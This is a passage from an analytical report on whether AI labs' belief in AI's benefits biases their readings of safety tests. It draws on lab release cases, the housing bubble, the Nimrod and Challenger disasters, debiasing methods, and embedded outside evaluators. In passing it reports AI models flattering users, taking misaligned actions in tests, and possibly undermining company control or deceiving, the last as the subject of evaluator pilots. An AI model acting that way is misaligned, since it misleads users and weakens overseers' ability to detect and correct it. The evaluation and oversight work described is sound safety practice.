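None of these cases shows that anyone read a result as reassuring because they believed in AI's benefits. The documents hardly mention what the decision-makers hoped AI would do, and each case has other plausible explanations, such as haste, commercial pressure, a technical oversight or an honest judgement about weak evidence. The staff survey comes closest to the pattern psychologists describe, since Anthropic checked only the unwelcome answers. But Anthropic also published those answers and took the precaution they would have required.

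The public cases are also a selected sample. Labs choose most of what outsiders learn, and those that disclose more give their critics more material. Anthropic appears so often here partly because it publishes so much. A lab that misread a result and said nothing would not appear at all, unless the model later caused visible harm. Overly cautious readings are even harder to detect, because nobody can show that an unreleased model would have been safe. Nobody can therefore tell from these cases how often labs favour reassuring interpretations.

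| Case | Evidence | Reading | Action | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good measurements, but some testers felt uneasy | Reassuring | OpenAI released it | Users got a flattering model, and OpenAI withdrew it within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests could not rule out help for novices in making bioweapons | Uncertain | Anthropic added safeguards and released it | The filters did not cover contractors' platforms for 11 months |
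| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research, February 2026 | High automated scores; 5 of 16 staff worried at first | Reassuring, but in a "gray zone" | Anthropic released it with an extra report | METR agreed that the risk was very low, using outside evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.6, biology, February 2026 | Over the limit on six short tasks, but many critical failures in the trial | Reassuring, but less clear than Anthropic wanted | Anthropic released it | Anthropic raised its February risk rating because of the missing filters |
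| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very strong cybersecurity skills and some misaligned actions | Worrying | Anthropic limited access | A few contractors used the model without permission |
| Anthropic's models of July 2026, AI research | Tests too easy; research faster, but not twice as fast | Reassuring, with less confidence | Anthropic did not apply the threshold's extra safeguards | METR thought the models might have crossed the threshold |
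| Anthropic's misalignment rating, August 2026 | Incidents in tests, against arguments for "very low" | Cautious | Anthropic raised the rating to "low" | METR agreed with "low" but found the report inadequate |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Just short of the standard for staying within its tasks | Cautious | OpenAI shelved it | None, because the model never reached the public |

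## Has belief, apart from pay, misled insiders in other industries?

The labs' documents aren't enough to separate the influence of belief from that of money, because many of the people who judge a model also gain from its release. Other industries offer more evidence because investigators can read internal records and question the people involved after a disaster. Economists could even check what insiders had done with their own money after the American housing crash.

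### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had contributed to the boom by packaging mortgages into securities and selling them to investors, which gave lenders less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Many people later assumed the bankers had seen the crash coming and carried on for the bonuses. Lawsuits uncovered emails in which some bankers called the securities garbage.

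Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this explanation by looking at how bankers bought and sold their own homes. A banker might knowingly sell bad mortgages for a bonus, but he gets no bonus for overpaying for his own house. If he expects a crash, he should sell, or at least avoid buying more.

The researchers took names from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in early 2006, and traced 400 mid-level managers through public property records. Many of them were responsible for valuing the securities. The researchers compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers outside property law, both matched to the managers by age and place of work. The analysts are the more useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special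 knowledge of mortgages.

| Per 100 homeowners | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced: managers | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced: analysts | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced: lawyers | 3.4 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought: managers | 9.7 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought: analysts | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
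| Second or more expensive homes bought: lawyers | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

The managers did not rush to sell before the crash, and they bought more homes than either of the other groups. In 2005 they made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, after adjusting for age and ownership of several homes. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the other gaps in purchases were smaller and could be. The managers bought especially eagerly in Southern California, where the bubble was much larger than in New York.

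The managers also lost money on their own property dealings. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's dealings from 2000 to 2010 with keeping the homes they started with. By this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Those who sold the securities, whom the public most suspected of knowing better, did 6 points worse than those who bought them for investors.

Bonuses may have given the managers more to spend, but their home purchases don't suggest that they expected a crash. The average income of managers who bought a home was 37% higher during the boom than before it, compared with 16% for the analysts. Managers who foresaw a crash should also have foreseen the end of their bonuses, and bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes. Instead, the average price the managers paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income. They then sold many of these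 homes in 2007 and 2008, so they hadn't just bought them to live in for a long time. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price, much as the other groups did, so they didn't leave more of the risk to their lenders.

This is good evidence against the idea that most of these managers secretly expected house prices to collapse across the country. It is weaker evidence about what they thought of the riskiest loans, which went to people much poorer than themselves. Some managers may also have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show.

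A more important limit is that the study can't fully separate belief from pay. Cheng and colleagues point out that badly designed pay can distort what people believe, and that their tests can't show why the managers were wrong. Someone who earns his living from mortgages may come to think well of them through motivated reasoning. The study therefore distinguishes sincere error from cynicism, but the bonuses may still have caused the error. Similarly, an AI tester could sincerely believe a model is safe because she owns shares in the company.

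Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) cites other research on the banks that is consistent with this. They kept many of their own mortgage securities and lost heavily on them. Their analysts understood fairly well what would happen to the securities if house prices fell, but thought a large fall very unlikely. A lab could likewise describe accurately what a dangerous model would be able to do, but badly underestimate the chance that its newest model is dangerous.

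### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) would have prevented it. The Ministry of Defence had just obtained a safety case. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books, but it had missed the main dangers.

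In the review summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assumed this saw the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that he compared their work to archaeology because they dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, instead of looking for ways it might be unsafe.

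The assumption mattered most for hazards that nobody had finished assessing. Someone who is sure an aircraft is safe will see an unassessed fire hazard as a gap in the paperwork rather than a reason to investigate. The contractor, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. One of them was the risk of fire from the hot-air duct. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it gave the impression that the job was complete. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without having read any of the reports. The ministry's project team didn't read them carefully, and when it later rated the outstanding hazards, it called the fire risk "tolerable".

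An open question was now being treated as an acceptable risk, though nobody had found good evidence that the danger was small. In November 2004 a duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the safety case went ahead and the aircraft kept flying.

Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had changed. Engineers had extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, and Haddon-Cave found that both changes had introduced design flaws that contributed to the fire. Flights before 1989 were therefore little evidence of how dangerous it was to refuel with this equipment. The safety record of earlier AI models goes out of date even faster.

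Belief was one cause among several. *The Nimrod Review* found that the part of the ministry that maintained aircraft was under great pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and that financial targets had displaced safety as a priority. It also found that BAE Systems had deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards remained open. Sincere belief in the aircraft doesn't explain BAE's silence, but it does help explain why the ministry, which gained nothing from paying for a defective safety case, asked so few questions about it.

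### Challenger's damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates of the chance of main engine failure also differed widely. Managers again said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the company that built the engines said 1 in 10,000, and NASA engineers who reported to those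 managers said 1 in 300.

Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight without losing a crew, but this record did little to support the managers' estimate because it was likely even if the risk was much higher. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000.

The flights had also produced warnings. On several, hot gas had eroded the seals, which the designers had not expected. In one case the gas had eaten a third of the way through the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that this misused the term. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. NASA had a formula for predicting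 erosion, but engineers had fitted it to scattered data, and actual erosion could easily be twice the prediction.

NASA had loosened its rules for the engines in a similar way. Originally, a part could fly for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. Then engineers found cracks in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the flight limit at that same time, which left no margin. It also stopped counting cracks as failures, only broken blades, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

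Each change came with an argument that sounded reasonable, and some may have been correct. This makes it hard to judge an AI lab by a single revised threshold. Anthropic's reason for loosening its limit in the virus trial, for instance, may well be sound. Feynman objected to a series of NASA's changes, nearly all of which made it easier to keep flying.

Richard Feynman offered two explanations for the NASA managers' confidence. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure government funding, or they may have sincerely believed their own figure. He didn't decide between the two. He also thought the launch schedule had created pressure to relax the standards, because engineers couldn't solve problems quickly enough to meet the original ones on time.

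In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that sincere belief misled the people who worked on the shuttle. In her account, both engineers and managers analysed the damaged seals after each flight and found reasons to think the next one would be safe. Each safe flight made the damage seem more normal, until only something worse would have alarmed them. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Most people followed NASA's rules as they understood them. Vaughan thought that pressure to launch had shaped what everyone regarded as normal, so no manager had to choose consciously between the schedule and the crew.

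Not everyone shared this belief. The evening before the launch, some engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold for the seals, but their managers overruled them. In *Piper 25*, a 2013 speech published by Judiciary UK, Haddon-Cave used Vaughan's phrase for the fuel leaks that people had come to accept on the Nimrod.

### Why denial can spread through a group

Vaughan describes how a group gradually gets used to a danger. Bénabou uses a model to suggest why colleagues who have all seen the same bad news may ignore it together, even if nobody pays them to. He assumes that people enjoy looking forward to success and suffer from dreading failure, so they have a motive to forget bad news or explain it away.

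In the model, each member of a group decides whether to carry on with a shared project. A person's eventual payoff is

θ × [α × (own effort) + (1 − α) × (average effort of the others)]

where effort is 1 for someone who carries on and 0 for someone who stops. The project's value, θ, is θH if the news is good and θL if it is bad. The share α measures how much the result depends on a person's own choice, and q is the chance of good news.

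If the others ignore bad news when θL is below zero, their work does harm, some of which will fall on anyone who shares their fate. This makes the truth more painful to face, so denial spreads. If θL is above zero, their work still does some good. In Bénabou's example, a bank's staff keep issuing ordinary, safe mortgages in a mild recession. Their optimism makes the truth easier to bear, so a colleague has less reason to deny it.

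When θL is negative, the group can get stuck in either state. Both universal realism and universal denial can be stable if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

and people care about their expectations to a middling degree. The right-hand side is the harm that a person would suffer from the others' denial, so the condition is easier to meet in a group whose members depend heavily on one another.

For example, ten people work on a project. If they all carry on, each will gain 10 if the project is sound and lose 10 if it is flawed. Each person contributes a tenth of the result, so α is 0.1. Good news is 90% likely, so q is 0.9. The left side of the condition is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the condition holds. Carrying on takes 0.5 in effort from each person, and each point of gain or loss they expect adds 0.12 in hope or dread. Bad news arrives, and each person can either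 face it and stop or deny it and carry on.

| What his nine colleagues do | His total if he faces the news | His total if he denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Face the news and stop | 0 | −0.30 |
| Deny it and carry on | −10.08 | −9.54 |

If his colleagues stop, he does best to stop too. Denial would give him 1.2 in pleasant expectations, but effort would take away 0.5 and damage from his own work another 1. If they carry on, he does best to join them. He will lose 9 from their work whatever he does, and facing this would add 1.08 in dread. Joining them raises that loss to 10 and adds 0.5 in effort, but until the loss arrives he expects a gain of 8, which is worth 0.96 to him. (He expects 8 and not 10 because he knows he tends to ignore bad news, so he allows for a 10% chance that the project is flawed.) Each person is then acting sensibly given what the others do, but they all end up far worse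 off than if they had all stopped.

Bénabou also finds that staff tend to follow their manager into realism or denial, because the manager's decisions affect the staff more than the staff's decisions affect the manager.

Some of these assumptions fit an AI lab well. Bénabou expects denial to be most common in businesses with complex new technology that is usually profitable but could occasionally cause a disaster, and among people who can't escape the consequences. A researcher who moved to another lab would still be exposed to an AI catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases also has more hope to lose by facing bad news.

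Other assumptions of the model fit AI labs less well. In the model everyone gets the same news, but testers at a lab may know much more about a result than their colleagues. A tester with clear evidence of danger might also be able to stop a release, so she has more reason to be realistic than the individual in the example, who can hardly change the outcome. Lab staff in collective denial about the danger would also be unlikely to have signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. If staff are in denial about anything, it is more likely to be something narrower, such as whether their own safeguards will work.

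In Bénabou's model, worse news can shock people out of denial, because their own mistakes now harm them more. But it can also push a realistic group into denial if the members' fates are closely tied. When Bénabou published the model, nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He supported the model with experiments on individuals and accounts of failures such as Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

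### Disasters picked in hindsight

People study Nimrod and Challenger because they ended in disaster, which makes it easy to overestimate how much harm a belief did. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 engineering teams assume their product is safe, and 1% of all teams have a disaster whatever they assume. There will be nine disasters among the confident teams and one among the doubtful ones. An investigator who studies only the disasters will find the belief in nine cases out of ten, although it made no difference. Learning whether the belief was dangerous would also require counting the confident teams whose products never failed.

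Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter. The duct was one of many hazards on the Nimrod team's list, and nobody at the time knew which one would kill 14 people. Neither problem excuses signing off reports without reading them, but both make it harder to estimate how often confident insiders are wrong. The study of mortgage managers is stronger evidence because it has comparison groups, but it covers only one bubble, which economists study because it burst.

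The insiders' beliefs also differed from belief in AI's benefits. The mortgage managers thought housing was a good investment, and the people responsible for the Nimrod and the shuttle thought their machines were safe. Many people at NASA presumably also believed that space travel was good for humanity, but Feynman's evidence doesn't show that this belief made them misjudge the seals.

A case from medicine comes closer. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,498 such patients to one of two drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died,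 compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

The drug makers earned money from these prescriptions, but most of the doctors who wrote them presumably just wanted to help their patients. They had good evidence that the drugs suppressed irregular beats, and took this as a sign that the drugs would also prevent deaths. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the doctors were wrong about the benefit itself. Someone who expects an AI model to speed up medical research may be right about that and still be wrong about whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

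## Which practices could counter reassuring readings?

The trial of heart drugs could overturn the doctors' belief because the researchers had decided beforehand to count deaths instead of irregular heartbeats. AI labs could borrow that practice, along with others from physics, engineering and psychology. Most of these practices have some evidence to support them in their original fields, but hardly anyone has tested them on people who judge frontier models.

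### Fixing the rules before the results

A team that decides what its results mean after seeing them can move a threshold, drop an unfavorable test or repeat an alarming one. To prevent this, the lab can write down before testing which tests it will run, how many times, what score counts as a warning and how it will respond.

The rule on repeats matters because repeating only the alarming runs can make a model look safer than it is. If a model has an even chance of an alarming score on each run, this could cut the chance of reporting an alarm to one in eight. If the team instead always does three runs and reports an alarm when at least two are alarming, the chance stays at one in two. Anthropic followed up only with the worried respondents to its staff survey. A rule agreed beforehand could have prevented this.

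The best evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. A benefit was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers rarely registered their main outcome publicly in advance, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary treatment had also improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to add anything.

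Researchers can also register a plan and then ignore it. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. Only nine reported their outcomes correctly. The others left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. Someone outside the team would therefore need to compare a lab's plan with the system card. Even then, a team that expects its model to pass may sincerely choose a lenient threshold, and setting it in advance would only make it permanent.

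### Forecasting the result

People also misremember what they expected. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A tester could similarly see an alarming score, feel that she had always expected it, and conclude that it needn't change her mind.

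A forecast written before a test can counter reassuring readings, especially if it covers what the tester would expect from a dangerous model as well as from a harmless one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. She writes that a dangerous model would have a 60% chance of exceeding a certain score, and a harmless one a 10% chance. If the model exceeds the score, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 24%. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 2.3%. She can still argue afterwards that the test was flawed, but she can't claim that a high score is no evidence of danger without contradicting her own forecast.

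The exercise can also show that a test is useless. If the team would release the model whatever the score, a low score can't be the team's reason for releasing it.

Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training made people in forecasting tournaments about world events 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters. Those forecasters learned the right answers within months, but a tester may never learn whether a model was dangerous. If she prefers to conclude that a model is safe, she could also forecast that harmless models often get high scores, which would make a high score weaker evidence of danger.

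### Hiding which model is which

Physicists sometimes stop looking for mistakes once a measurement agrees with the accepted value. Klein and Roodman (2005) describe the usual remedy in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*. A computer adds a secret number to the result, and the team makes all its corrections without knowing whether they move the answer in the direction it hopes for. The team learns the number only when the analysis is final.

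In a dangerous-capability test, the equivalent is to hide who or what produced each answer. Graders of bioweapon plans would not know whether the writer had used the new model, an older one or only the internet.

Medical trials offer some evidence that blinding matters. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) examined 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. The unblinded assessors, who knew which patients had received the treatment, exaggerated its effect by 36% on average, measured by odds ratios. But *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Moustgaard et al., 2020) compared whole trials with and without blinding and found no average difference in estimated effects. Blinding probably helps most where assessors have to use judgement, as they do when grading bioweapon plans.

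A lab could go further and test its release committee with planted results. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO collaboration, which searches for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to its data. Their colleagues analysed it for about six months before learning that it was false. A release committee could likewise receive several anonymous sets of results, including one from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be dangerous. If the committee found reasons to clear that model, the lab would have evidence that its reviews were too lenient.

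Blinding would fail if graders recognised a model by its style, or if everyone knew that only one new model was awaiting release. It also can't correct a standard that is too lenient for every model.

### Asking what the opposite result would have meant

A team that already knows a test's result can still ask whether it would have trusted the test if the result had been the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried this in *Considering the Opposite*, using the same kind of mixed evidence on the death penalty as in the 1979 experiment. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Telling people to be unbiased made no real difference, but telling them to consider the opposite removed the bias in how they rated the studies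 and stopped their views from becoming more extreme.

This suggests that a lab will achieve little by telling testers to be fair, but might help by giving them a specific question to answer. Suppose 20 volunteers did no better with a model than without it. The team would ask whether it would have called 20 volunteers too few if they had done much better with the model. Asking this takes almost no effort, but the people answering may themselves be biased, and after the tenth model they may answer by habit.

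Asking people for too many counter-arguments can strengthen the bias it is meant to reduce. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. People found it hard to list ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been inevitable, which increased their hindsight bias. A tester who struggles to list ten ways her model could be dangerous might similarly conclude that it is safe.

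### Using past projects and imagining failure

These practices don't help a lab that underestimates how long its safeguards will take. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). Planners choose a group of similar past projects, work out how far each overran, and add enough to their own estimate to be as certain as they want of staying within it. The promoters of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh had budgeted £320 million, including a 25% reserve. Based on past rail projects, they needed about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

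In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared this method with two standard ones on 56 real projects, mostly in construction. Reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. A lab could use it to forecast how long its own safeguards will take to build. If eight of its last ten safeguards took no more than 1.6 times as long as planned, it should allow 3.2 months for one that its engineers expect to take two. But few labs have built ten comparable safeguards, and a hopeful planner can dismiss the late ones as exceptions.

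To find what planners leave out, a team can run a premortem, in which members imagine that the plan has already failed and each write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), writing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The research he cited, *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), counted and classified the reasons people gave but did not check whether they were correct, so it doesn't show that improvement.

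Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) ran a more direct test in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 people a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but the experiment did not show that their lower confidence was more accurate. In an AI lab, a premortem also gives people with private doubts a polite way to raise them. It would achieve nothing if the team kept its release date regardless of the dangers it listed.

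### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

All these practices are meant to make the people judging a model less biased. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, instead accept the bias and propose countering it with an opposing one. They treat writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, because developers may be trying to show that their system is safe rather than find out whether it is. They would let developers make their strongest argument and have other people look for its flaws, much as a court hears a defence lawyer and a prosecutor.

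The work has four stages:

1. The lab puts together a team with varied expertise, for example in cybersecurity, safety engineering and frontier AI.
2. The team attacks its own argument in regular sessions, with the help of premortems and checklists, and records every doubt.
3. Experts elsewhere in the company, who did not help write the safety case, look for more doubts.
4. Outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers do the same.

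After each round of criticism, the team must change the system or the argument to answer the doubts it can, and openly list the rest as remaining risks. The checklist includes questions about particular biases, such as whether the team has looked for other interpretations of evidence that seems to support safety, and whether its schedule is based on a realistic group of past projects.

Barrett and colleagues report no trial of the method. They cite practitioners' experience, including an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. Someone involved said the reviewers discovered this partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

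They argue that the two sides' biases will cancel out, or at least substantially correct each other. Assigning people to sides does create opposite biases. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence did.

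But opposite biases cancel only if they are about equally strong. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 2%. The developers put it at 0.5%, a quarter of the true figure, and the challengers put it at 8%, four times too high. A judge who takes the geometric mean of the two estimates gets 2%. But if the challengers have three weeks and limited access while the developers have had six months, the challengers may find little and settle for 1%. The judge then gets about 0.7%.

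Developers and challengers won't correct each other when they make the same mistake, such as wrongly assuming that a monitoring system works. There may also be nobody in the company willing to argue that the whole approach to safety is wrong.

Research on groups also suggests that someone who pretends to disagree is less useful than someone who really does. Schwenk's review *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) found that groups with an appointed critic made better decisions than those that simply followed an expert's advice. But in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people came up with better solutions when facing a real dissenter than when facing someone playing the part. A lab that has mostly hired people who believe in AI's benefits may have to look outside the lab for real disagreement.

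### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Outside reviewers can disagree with a lab without risking a career there. OpenAI says outside reviewers provide "additional protections against self-confirmation". How much protection they provide depends on what the lab lets them see and publish.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These tests also can't show whether a company monitors all its models or how it responds to worrying behaviour.

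METR had already obtained more access for some reviews. In 2025, it assessed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage. METR read unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence, and both the report and the review changed as a result. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally.

The September 2026 agreement went further, with Amodei committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators. These evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's, including an office, a badge and a company laptop. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms, and said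 evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

METR published its first results on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed employees about 15 times and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

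Without this access, METR could not have pointed out a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In August, the public report said that the company's research had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would have worried more about "roughly two" than about "not yet two", particularly because two was the threshold.

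Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic used that power on most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A committee of the British parliament then asked about the missing passages. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide them and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

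A company can also influence a review by limiting the questions it covers. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

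OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements, and the table compares them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
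|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Question | How much does AI speed up Anthropic's research? | Do models try to undermine the company's control, and would it notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour? |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, and evaluators can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information, and evaluators can't publish results on models used only internally |

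All three groups can tell readers when such limits affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation, so someone with authority over the company will see what the public can't. But its report won't cover internal models, which are often more capable than anything the company has released.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, that there were no standards for this work yet, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice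 of groups but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite answer (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

Even a reviewer with full access may not change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for outsiders to verify or falsify. It also warns that these reviews may achieve little if they have no influence on the company's decisions.

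### Whether the reviewers share the labs' beliefs

Reviewers who depend on a company for money have a reason to please it. Besides METR, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Huamani, Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that the whole industry would probably fund.

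A large experiment supports pooled funding. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met pollution limits, and the plants cut their pollution.

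Assigning auditors at random and funding them centrally removes a reason to please the client, but it doesn't change what they believe. Frontier AI also has few qualified reviewers, and they move in the same circles as lab staff. One member of METR's team had negotiated a job with Anthropic and declined the offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an evaluator. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, although OpenAI's stated grounds for refusal are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

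Many reviewers presumably chose this work because AI worries them, so they may be less inclined than the labs to read a result as reassuring. But they could share other beliefs with the labs, such as the belief that skilled researchers can make these models safe with enough time and access. In its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports, METR often criticised the evidence but agreed with the overall ratings. That agreement could mean that the ratings were right, or that METR and Anthropic had the same blind spot. Nobody appears to have surveyed outside evaluators about the benefits they expect from AI.

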